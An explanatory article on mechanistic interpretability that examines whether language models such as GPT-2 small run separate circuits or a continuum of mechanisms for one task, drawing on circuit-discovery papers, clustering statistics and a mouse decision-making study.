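# Do neural networks use discrete strategies or a continuum of mechanisms?

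## What would it mean for a network to use separate strategies?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training process adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out by examining the network's insides. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common starting point, which is that training produces parameters that implement "neural algorithms", with different parts of the network responsible for different steps. This leaves open how many such algorithms one network holds for one kind of task, and whether they can be counted at all. A network might switch between a handful of separate procedures, or it might vary its computation from input to input with no clear boundaries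 between procedures.

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a well-known test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". It still predicts "Mary" when the sentence starts "When John and Mary" instead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences of this kind. The model could reach "Mary" in the same way for both prompts, or in a different way for each.

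### Looking inside

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. The lists then pass through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's list separately. Heads and blocks take the lists as input and add their output to them, and this running total is called the residual stream. The numbers computed at any point for a particular input are called activations. At the end, the model converts the last token's list into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Its preference for "Mary" over "John" is the difference between their logits, which averages 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' sentences.

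Researchers can also interfere with the computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over some reference sentences. Wang and colleagues preferred the average, because later components may depend on the usual value. Patching replaces an activation with the one that the same component produces on a different input, such as a sentence of the same shape with three unrelated names, and the experimenter measures how much the logits change. Patching every component requires a separate run for each, which takes a lot of compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore uses attribution scores, as many other papers do. One common score multiplies the change in an activation between two inputs by the rate at which the output responds to that activation, averaged over points between the two inputs. These scores estimate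 the effect of patching each component and can be computed for all components at once.

A circuit is the subset of components and connections that such tests single out as responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, some use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what survives. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define this faithfulness as

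faithfulness = (D(circuit) − D(nothing)) / (D(full model) − D(nothing))

where D is the logit difference and "nothing" is the baseline with no working circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model. Wang and colleagues, with a simpler ratio, put theirs at 87%.

A circuit can be highly faithful even if the network has a second mechanism for the same task. Suppose a network runs two identical circuits in parallel and either one suffices. A researcher who finds only one of them will score it as perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues, who give this toy example, found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they ablated all the main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Rai and colleagues point out that the usual method for finding circuits, which averages attribution scores over a whole dataset before choosing components,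 returns one circuit whether or not the examples share a mechanism.

Comparing the two "Mary" prompts therefore requires tracing each one separately. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) traced such a pair in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and found that the same attention heads were active in both but the features were "completely different". A feature is a direction in the activations that a helper network isolates because it tends to track one recognisable thing. "Mary" activated a feature for an entity that follows "and" when John was named first, and one for the likely main topic of the text when Mary was named first. Two prompts are thin evidence, and Ge and colleagues call their reading non-rigorous. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) give it firmer support in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced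 a circuit for each of many prompts, and GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters by the order of the names. One name-copying head appeared in both clusters but received markedly different signals in each.

So the model used one strategy if the units are heads, and two if they are features or signals. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of a network. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement, so a claim about how many strategies a network has is incomplete unless it specifies the unit.

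### Four pictures, one formula

A single formula covers the main possibilities:

output(x) ≈ Σₖ wₖ(x) · mₖ(x)

Here x is the input, mₖ(x) is what mechanism k would contribute by itself, and wₖ(x) is the weight given to that mechanism on this input. A hypothetical model has logit differences of 4, 3 and 2 on three prompts. Each row of the table below reproduces those numbers exactly.

| Picture | Prompt A: 4 | Prompt B: 3 | Prompt C: 2 |
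|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 1 × 4 (mechanism 1) | 1 × 3 (mechanism 1) | 1 × 2 (mechanism 2) |
| Graded mixture | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 | 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 |
| Recombined parts | 8 parts × 0.5 | 6 parts × 0.5 | 4 parts × 0.5 |
| Continuum: 4/(1 + t) | t = 0 | t = 1/3 | t = 1 |

Under switching, the network has a few mechanisms whose weights are nearly all-or-nothing on each prompt, so we can say which mechanism handled it. A graded mixture also has a few mechanisms that we can name, but they all act on every prompt, so we can't attribute a prompt to just one of them.

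With recombined parts, a network might have a thousand small pieces, each contributing 0.5 when active. Prompt A uses pieces 1 to 8, prompt B uses 5 to 10, and prompt C uses 2, 7, 10 and 31. The weights are all-or-nothing here too, but this isn't switching, because no selection recurs often enough to be worth naming as a strategy. If pieces 1 to 8 were always active together, that group would be a strategy, and this would become a case of switching.

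In a continuum, the sum has only one term, whose mechanism depends on a parameter t that varies smoothly with the input. The outputs in that row could also come from blending two fixed mechanisms, because any number between 2 and 4 is a blend of 2 and 4. The difference shows only in outputs richer than a single number. For example, suppose a mechanism rotates an arrow by an angle t. Starting from (1, 0), a turn of 0° gives (1, 0), a turn of 90° gives (0, 1), and their even blend is (0.5, 0.5). A turn of 45° gives (0.71, 0.71), which is longer than the blend, so averaging the two end points does not produce the halfway rotation.

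Doubling every mₖ and halving every wₖ leaves the formula's output unchanged, and with enough terms the formula can fit anything. The weights are therefore meaningful only when an experiment ties each mₖ to something that a researcher can ablate or patch. The difference between switching and mixing is also a matter of degree. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) approximates trained networks with a sum of this form, in which each mₖ is a linear model and one setting controls how sharply the weights favour the closest match. For an input at distance 0.2 from one group and 0.4 from another, a setting of 1 gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45, while a setting of 30 makes the larger weight exceed 0.99. The paper uses a high setting because predictions that draw on few models are easier to explain. That seems sensible for its purpose, but sharpness chosen for this reason is not evidence that the original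 network switches.

### Variation across inputs, training and networks

The main question is whether a single trained network's mechanism changes from one input to the next while its parameters stay fixed. People often answer it with evidence about a different question.

Mechanisms also change during training. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and measured how much of each example's circuit recurred across other examples of the same task. Recurrence peaked within the first 32 billion training tokens and then declined. Whether a network uses discrete strategies or a continuum can therefore depend on when in training one examines it. A sudden change during training does not imply that the finished network has two mechanisms, since the older one may have disappeared.

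Separately trained networks can also differ from each other. When Franco and colleagues traced Pythia-160M, a model similar in size to GPT-2 small, its circuits grouped by the surface wording of the prompt, whereas GPT-2 small's had grouped by name order. The comparison shows that a list of strategies found in one network may not apply to another, though it does not isolate the cause because the two models had different training data. If half of a hundred networks always used one algorithm and the other half always used another, a survey of all hundred would find two sharply separate clusters even though no single network ever switched algorithms.

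### The pieces of a ReLU network

Many networks are discrete in one sense, but that alone doesn't settle whether they use separate strategies. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is always either on or off. A network with n such units has at most 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and within each pattern it computes a linear function plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern fill a convex region with flat sides, called a polytope. According to *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), inputs with the same pattern follow the same computational path. If each pattern counted as a strategy, every ReLU network would count as switching between strategies.

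A tiny network shows what goes wrong. Let it have inputs a and b, units u = max(0, a) and v = max(0, b), and output 2u + v. There are four patterns:

- both units on: output 2a + b
- only u on: output 2a
- only v on: output b
- both off: output 0

Some of these look like different strategies, since one ignores b and another ignores a. But even when two inputs share a pattern, their outputs can depend mostly on different variables. The inputs (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both turn both units on, but the first gives an output of 20.1, nearly all of it from a, and the second gives 10.2, nearly all of it from b.

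If we add a third unit, r = max(0, a + b − 1), which contributes 0.1r to the output, seven of the eight conceivable patterns occur, because r cannot be on while u and v are both off. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a general count for one layer of units that agrees with this. For three units and two inputs, it is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When the input moves from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.6), r switches on and the network enters a new piece with a new formula. The output there is 1.61, where the old formula would have given 1.60. The output does not jump at the boundary, because r starts from zero, so hardly anyone would call this a change of strategy.

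Larger networks also have far too many pieces. The upper limit for 300 units is 2³⁰⁰, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Real networks have far fewer pieces than their limits allow. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a 60-unit network has about 1,800 in a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space, and the number changes little during training. Even so, we can learn little about strategies from the count, because it can vary widely between layers of the same network. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise images such as handwritten digits and counted the patterns in each layer. In the first two layers, nearly every test image had its own pattern, which gives about a thousand patterns per digit. In the last layers of the larger networks, all the images of a class shared one pattern, mostly because earlier layers had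 already settled the answer.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) uses these pieces, called polytopes, as its unit of analysis and faces the same difficulty. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of one neuron, so they usually compute nearly the same thing. The paper therefore proposes treating groups of nearby polytopes as the meaningful unit. In an image classifier, polytope boundaries were packed more densely between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew in later layers. This supports the idea of regions separated by borders of varying density, but it doesn't establish a set of separate strategies, and researchers still have to choose how coarse the groups should be. Similar caution applies to built-in expert routing, where a model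 sends each token to a few of many sub-networks.

Many recent language models don't have even a finite list of linear maps, because they use smooth gates instead of on/off units. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the gates, attention patterns and normalisation of several models at their values for one input sequence. This gave a linear map that reproduced the model's output for that sequence with a relative error of about one in a million, but every other sequence needs its own map. Such models could still use separate strategies, because maps that vary smoothly can cluster into a few types with little in between. Finding out whether they do takes statistical tests over many inputs.

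## What evidence would tell separate strategies from a continuum?

Suppose a researcher has a list of attribution scores for each of a thousand prompts. Each list can be treated as a point's coordinates, so prompts with similar scores lie close together. The points should form separate clumps if the network switches between a few mechanisms, and spread out without gaps if its computation varies smoothly. Most clustering algorithms are designed on the assumption that clumps exist, so running one may not distinguish the two cases.

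### Invented groups and invisible groups

K-means, a very common clustering algorithm, divides any data into k clusters, where k is a number the researcher chooses. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

Clusters can "explain" most of the variance in data that has no groups. Points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 have a variance of 1/12. Cutting the line in the middle leaves each half with a variance of 1/48, because variance is proportional to the square of the width. Only a quarter of the original variance remains inside the two clusters, so they explain 75% of it. Cutting the line into k equal pieces explains 1 − 1/k² of the variance, which is 89% for three pieces and 94% for four.

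Separate strategies can just as easily look like a continuum. If two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, their combined distribution has two peaks only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of 1 and means at −m and +m, the curvature at the midpoint has the same sign as m² − 1, so the midpoint is a peak when m is below 1 and a dip when m is above 1. When the means are exactly two standard deviations apart, a cut at the midpoint would put 84% of the points in the correct group, but a histogram would show one hump. Extra measurements can help. If 20 independent scores each separate the groups by one standard deviation, the groups are √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations apart in the combined space.

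### Choosing a continuum to test against

The gap statistic compares the clusters with what the same algorithm finds in data that has no groups. *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) gives it as

Gap(k) = E*[log Wₖ] − log Wₖ

where Wₖ measures the scatter within k clusters and E* is an average over artificial reference datasets. The usual rule picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus a standard error.

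Each point in a clustering has a silhouette score. If a is the point's average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means the point is well inside its cluster, and a score of 0 means it is on the border between two clusters.

The table gives both measures for the evenly spread line and for two tight clumps, one between 0 and 0.1 and the other between 0.9 and 1. The values assume large samples, squared distances for W and an evenly spread reference.

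| Measure | Even spread | Two clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by two clusters | 75% | 99.6% |
| Variance explained by a random split | about 0% | about 0% |
| Average silhouette, two clusters | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Gap for 1, 2 and 3 clusters | 0, 0, 0 | −0.89, 3.22, 2.88 |

A common rule of thumb treats a silhouette score above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure, and the even spread scores above that threshold. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so it cannot show that there are no groups. The gap statistic gives the correct answer in both cases here.

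Rai and colleagues use a random split as a baseline for circuits. They divide the prompts at random into as many groups as the clustering produced, find a circuit for each group, and check whether the real clusters give more distinct circuits. Beating this baseline can show that a clustering tracks some real difference between prompts, but not that there is a break between them, because cutting an evenly spread line of prompts in the middle also easily beats a random split.

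The gap statistic has its own weakness in the reference data. *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012), an astronomy paper, describes two common choices. Both fill a box evenly, either over the observed range of each measurement or along the main directions of the data. But a continuum can have other shapes, such as points spaced evenly along a half-circle. Cutting that curve into two arcs removes 68% of the variance and three arcs removes 85%, compared with 60% and about 71% for the box around it. The gap keeps growing as clusters are added, so the rule would report several groups even though the curve has no breaks.

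Researchers have had related problems with real data. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) collects reports that the gap statistic overestimates the number of clusters and can fail when clusters differ in density. Rai and colleagues found that it split their smaller single-task datasets too finely, and set the number of clusters themselves.

A better null hypothesis would be a specific continuous model of the network's behaviour. For example, attribution scores might change smoothly with the position of the word that a prompt asks about, with some added noise. A researcher could fit that model, generate artificial scores from it, and process them exactly as the real scores were processed. Clusters in the real scores would favour switching only if they were sharper than those in the artificial scores. The processing has to match because it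 can make a gradual change look abrupt. Before clustering, Rai and colleagues record only which connections carry 99% of a prompt's attribution, so a connection that fades gradually appears to switch from on to off in one step.

### Trying one group's circuit on another

Even well-separated clusters of circuits may not reflect different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which a random series of words appears, other words follow, and the model has to continue the series when it starts again. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, added a mixed control condition, and extracted 75 circuits.

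Most of the apparent difference between circuits from different bands came from the extraction procedure, which has to select among redundant connections. In the largest model, the overlap between these circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) averaged a surprisingly low 0.37. When the researchers repeated the extraction within one band using fresh examples, the overlap still averaged only 0.39.

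A transfer test is more informative, because it checks whether a circuit found on one group of inputs works on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in only one band's circuit, added them to the core shared by all five conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band where they had found the connections. They call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

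A circuit may do worse on new inputs by chance, so Rai and colleagues count a failure to transfer only when the drop in performance exceeds the variation they get by resampling the test prompts. Circuits can also transfer in only one direction, which might mean that one mechanism includes the other but can also reflect circuit size. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from more common words reached 72% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

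The results also depend on how the experimenter switches off the rest of the network. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this more lenient test raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, which could make almost any transfer look successful. The replacement values also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a small but statistically significant advantage for a band's own connections when they replaced activations with those from altered prompts. The advantage was no longer significant with averages and nearly disappeared with zeros, but zeros also pushed the larger models close to chance, which left little to measure.

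### Disabling one mechanism at a time

If two mechanisms are separate, it should be possible to break either one without breaking the other. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with acquired reading disorders. One could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. The other could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. A natural explanation is that people have a store of known words and a separate set of rules for sounding words out, and that each patient had lost one of the two.

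Bayat Makou and colleagues used this test to check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. In these six models, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Transfer was −6%, compared with 81–97% for word frequency on the same scale. So an insensitive test probably doesn't explain the earlier negative result.

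A double dissociation can still arise from a single shared resource. Suppose one task loses 10 percentage points for every unit of damage, while a second is unharmed up to four units and then loses 25 points per unit. After three units of damage, the scores are 70% and 100%. After eight, they are 20% and 0%. The lightly damaged system does better on the second task than on the first, and the heavily damaged system does the reverse. But the lightly damaged system scores higher than the other on both tasks, which reveals the shared resource. A dissociation is more convincing when each damaged system beats the other on one task.

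Researchers dispute whether a network without modules can produce a double dissociation. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network with no separable components that pronounced words via their meaning. Damage could still impair concrete words more than abstract ones, or the reverse. Bullinaria considers the disagreement largely one of terminology, and argues that distributed networks produce only single dissociations once researchers exclude very small networks, where single neurons can act as modules, and control for how common and how regular the words are. Without those controls, general damage to one network could produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that inferring modules from double dissociations does not work as a general rule.

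Experimenters have an advantage with artificial networks because they can see which parts they removed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of attention heads whose removal made models' answers resemble one of two types of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The sets for the two types usually shared many heads. In one model, removing a single head was enough to produce one type, and that head was also among the 578 whose removal produced the other. The different symptoms therefore did not imply separate circuits.

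Ablation can understate a mechanism's importance too, if backup heads take over as they did in GPT-2 small. It can also put a network into states that never occurred in training. For this reason, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats the effects as a stress test of the model, not as a description of what the removed component normally does.

### Changing the input gradually

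Transfer and ablation usually compare two groups of inputs, but the two ends of a continuum can differ as much as two separate strategies. Rai and colleagues found that in Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits fell steadily as the positions moved apart, which looks more like a continuum than the two separate mechanisms that these scores alone would suggest.

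A more direct test is to change one kind of input into the other in small steps and record what happens inside the model. The final answer is a poor guide, because a model that picks its top-scoring option has to jump at some point. Suppose the logit difference between answers A and B is 10 − 20t, where t runs from 0 at the first input to 1 at the second. The difference falls at a constant rate, but the chosen answer flips at t = 0.5. Probabilities are misleading too. If A and B are the only options, the probability of A falls from 88% at t = 0.4 to 12% at t = 0.6 and barely changes near either end, so a plot of it would look like an abrupt change.

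Measuring logits removes this distortion but isn't enough. If two mechanisms give the same answer, the logits can stay flat while one replaces the other. Averaging can also hide switching, because if many prompts switch abruptly at different values of t, their average will fall smoothly. The researcher therefore needs to follow internal activations one prompt at a time, and ideally to patch or ablate each proposed mechanism at every step to see how much it contributes.

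Text is hard to vary gradually because there is no word halfway between "Mary" and "John". Researchers can instead vary something countable, such as the position of an item or the number of examples in the prompt. They can also blend the lists of numbers that represent two words, but the result may be unlike anything the model was trained on. Most of a network's operations are continuous, so in practice a "step" means a change confined to a narrow part of the range. If ordinary inputs rarely fall in that part, it is reasonable to say the network switches between strategies, even though intermediate cases exist.

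### A precedent from mouse decisions

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about animals. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) studied 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or the right. Mice sometimes get even easy trials wrong. The standard explanation was that these lapses were random, with the same chance on every trial that the mouse wasn't paying attention.

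The researchers instead fitted a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state persists or changes from trial to trial with fixed probabilities. In each state, a separate regression predicts the choice from the stimulus, a constant bias, the previous choice and the side of the previous stimulus. Discrete states are an assumption of such models. *How to build your latent Markov model* (Mews et al., 2024) explains that a hidden state can also take continuous values, such as an animal's location or the volatility of a market.

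A three-state model predicted held-out choices better than a single regression or the random-lapse model in all 37 mice. In the "engaged" state, choices depended mostly on the stimulus, and in the other two, mice favored left or right. One example mouse was 90% accurate when engaged and 60% and 58% accurate in the biased states. The median mouse spent 69% of its time engaged. Mice typically stayed in the engaged state for 24 trials and in a biased state for 12 or 13, and they switched states at least once in 83% of the 90-trial sessions.

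The three states could still be a gradual drift in engagement that the model had divided into three. Ashwood and colleagues therefore fitted a rival model that used the same kind of regression but let the weights drift continuously in a random walk. The three-state model predicted substantially better for every mouse. In simulations, the comparison correctly favoured the discrete model when the animal had discrete states, but the two models roughly tied when the animal drifted continuously. The discrete model's clear win on real mice is therefore good evidence against that kind of drift, though the comparison would have struggled to identify a continuum if there had been one. The comparison also didn't test other continuous models.

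The number of states is less certain. Predictions kept improving slightly with four and five states, but the researchers chose three for simplicity. The fourth state mostly split the engaged state into two versions with slightly different biases. Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2023) later found in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* that the best number varied from three to five across 13 mice. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) favoured four states in 123 mice and linked switches to recent choices, stimuli and rewards.

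Studies also differ in how they fit their models. Enwereuzor (2024) compared the code behind two of these studies in *A GLM-HMM deep dive*. Ashwood and colleagues first fitted one model to all the mice together and used it as the starting point for each mouse's own model, whereas Hulsey and colleagues fitted a model to each mouse directly. The shared starting point may explain some of the consistency that Ashwood and colleagues found across mice.

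Other results make the states look less like separate strategies. In two rats that *Diurnal rhythms of choice* (2026) examines closely, the three states differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus influenced the choice, so they could be three levels of one continuous variable. *One Brain, Multiple and Simultaneous Alternative Decision Strategies* (Neuroscience News, 2023) reports an experiment by Fanny Cazettes and colleagues in which mouse brains computed several strategies at once. *Mice in Maze Shed New Light on Rodent Learning and Cognition*, also from Neuroscience News, covers a study that applied a hidden Markov model to whole blocks of trials and found that mice persistently blended strategies. An animal can switch between states of behaviour even if each state is internally a mixture of strategies.

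### Separate signals in a continuous population

A population of neurons can carry two perfectly separable signals even if no group of neurons is dedicated to either. Suppose each neuron responds to two variables, p and q, with strength p·cos θ + q·sin θ, and the angle θ varies evenly from 0° to 360° across neurons. The neurons then form a smooth range of mixtures, with no distinct types. But adding up all the responses, each weighted by its neuron's cos θ, gives a total proportional to p, because the contributions of q cancel. Weighting by sin θ recovers q in the same way.

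*The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews similar findings from neural recordings in monkeys that judged vibrations on the skin. Sensory and categorical signals occupied nearly perpendicular directions in the activity of the whole population. But when the researchers used UMAP to arrange individual neurons by their response profiles, they found a continuous spread without distinct clusters. UMAP draws high-dimensional data in a few dimensions, which can distort distances and make separate groups look continuous, but the pattern persisted when they varied the method's settings.

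Clustering an artificial network's neurons might also reveal no groups, even if the network has two mechanisms that an experimenter could disable independently by removing one direction of activity at a time.

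## Does a language model run every example of a task through the same circuit?

Most circuit studies pick a task, such as working out who receives a drink, and find one circuit for it. But people decide which prompts count as the same task, and a model may handle those prompts in different ways. The standard procedure can't detect these differences because it averages over the prompts before selecting components.

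### One circuit by construction

For each prompt xᵢ, the researcher computes an attribution score s(e, xᵢ) for every edge e, where an edge is a connection from one component to a later one. The dataset's score for that edge is the average:

s(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ s(e, xᵢ)

The researcher ranks the edges by s(e) and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a chosen faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Because s(e) is an average over prompts, the resulting circuit can merge common mechanisms and omit rare ones. Suppose half the prompts depend on edge P and the other half on edge Q, and an edge scores 1 on prompts where it matters and 0 on the rest. Both edges average 0.5, so the circuit includes both, even though no prompt uses both. An edge that matters for only 2% of prompts averages 0.02 and will probably be left out.

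Rai and colleagues demonstrated the merging by mixing tasks on purpose. They used four:

- indirect object identification, the task with Mary, John and the drink
- entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model names the object in one of them
- addition, such as "10 + 50 ="
- sequence completion, in which a list of names repeats and the model continues it

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, they found one circuit from addition prompts, one from entity-binding prompts and one from an even mixture of the two. Each contained 5% of the model's edges. The table gives the circuits' faithfulness on new prompts. A negative score means the circuit did worse than the baseline with no working circuit.

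| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both, so someone who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

The mixed circuit looks like a union of the other two. About 28% of its edges appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's score. More than half of the addition circuit's edges were therefore unnecessary, which is a reason not to read much into exactly which edges a circuit contains.

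The result depends partly on how the scores are calculated. When Rai and colleagues used a cruder attribution method, which measures the output's sensitivity at a single point, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so in effect it covered only one task. The merging still occurred in seven of the nine task pairs they tried with this method, and in a slower test on GPT-2 small that ablated each edge directly. High faithfulness therefore doesn't rule out a mixture of tasks, though not every mixture produces a circuit that works for both.

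### Variations on one task

People wouldn't normally treat addition and questions about boxes as one task, so it matters more whether prompts that they do regard as one task share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. For indirect object identification, one variant has two people give a drink to a third, another adds a distracting sentence, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

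Researchers took pairs of variants that differed in one respect and tested, in up to three models, whether each variant's circuit transferred to the other. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

| Task | Pairs | Both transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
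| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Entity binding supplies about three-quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In sequence completion, by contrast, the circuits transferred every time, as we would expect if the model had one general procedure for copying a repeated pattern.

One-way transfer is hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from prompts that name Mary first scored 0.52 on prompts that name John first, while the John-first circuit scored 0.85 on them. On the Mary-first prompts, the John-first circuit scored 0.55, close enough to the Mary-first circuit's 0.59 to count as successful transfer. The John-first circuit might include the Mary-first mechanism, or the two might merely overlap.

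The seven two-way failures are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but they vary in strength. Changing names to letters caused a two-way failure in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, where the letter circuit scored 0.83, and the letter circuit scored 0.60 on name prompts, where the name circuit scored 0.73. Some other cases barely qualify. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the eighth item in a list scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, where the fourth item's own circuit scored 0.98. The unrounded gap of 5.9 percentage points counts as a failure because it exceeds the 5.3 points that resampling the prompts can produce, but it would be odd to say that a circuit with 92% faithfulness had missed the mechanism. The reverse direction is more convincing, since the fourth item's circuit scored 0.63 on questions about the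 eighth, where the eighth item's own circuit scored 0.93.

Edge overlap is less informative than transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 0.55 when one did and 0.54 when both did. Circuits from two halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, so most of the apparent difference between variants would also appear between circuits for the same variant.

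### Eight positions in a list

The position variants come closest to changing the input gradually. Each prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks about one of them, so the researcher can move the target from first to eighth one place at a time. In Qwen, the edge overlap between circuits for neighbouring positions was 0.60 to 0.76, and overlap fell steadily as the positions got further apart, reaching 0.41 between the first and the eighth.

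Transfer also weakened with distance, but less evenly. The table shows faithfulness in Qwen for two series of tests.

| Position | First-item circuit, tested at this position | This position's circuit, tested on the eighth item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

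The paper's main text gives the first-item circuit's score on first-item questions as 0.93, but the full results show 0.80. The 0.93 is the eighth-item circuit's score on eighth-item questions.

The first series falls gradually to position 7 and then drops sharply. The second mostly rises as the circuit's own position gets closer to the eighth, but it dips at position 5, whose circuit is weak in general. The decline is smoother in Llama, where the first-item circuit scored 0.97 on the first item, 0.88 on the fifth, 0.76 on the seventh and 0.52 on the eighth.

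The results fit a graded change better than a switch between two mechanisms somewhere in the middle of the list, although the last item seems to be special, at least in Qwen. A few mechanisms whose weights depend on position could produce both the slope and the drop. Rai and colleagues cite separate work that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding.

### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, a simple change to the standard procedure. Before any averaging, the researcher groups prompts with similar attribution scores, then finds a separate circuit for each group. Their version groups the prompts with k-means, without using labels for the task or variant each prompt came from.

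On mixtures of tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from a single task. GPT-2 small's mixture of two tasks produced seven clusters, so one task could span several clusters.

Within a task, the method separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. This shows only that the attribution scores differed. The researchers also tested each cluster's circuit on both variants. In four of the seven pairs, different circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed the pattern more weakly. Random splits of the same prompts showed a boundary in two of the seven. In the remaining pairs, where at least one circuit had transferred, clustering did not consistently beat random splits.

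The method finds large differences but is less reliable for subtle ones. The researchers also made clustering easier by setting the number of clusters within each task to the number of variants they had written. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right.

For the position variants, the clusters mostly separated prompts about the first and last items from the rest. In Qwen, one cluster contained 54 prompts, all about the first item, and another contained 58, 56 of them about the eighth. Prompts about the six middle positions were scattered across the other clusters. K-means had to return eight clusters even though it did not find eight natural groups.

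### One prompt at a time

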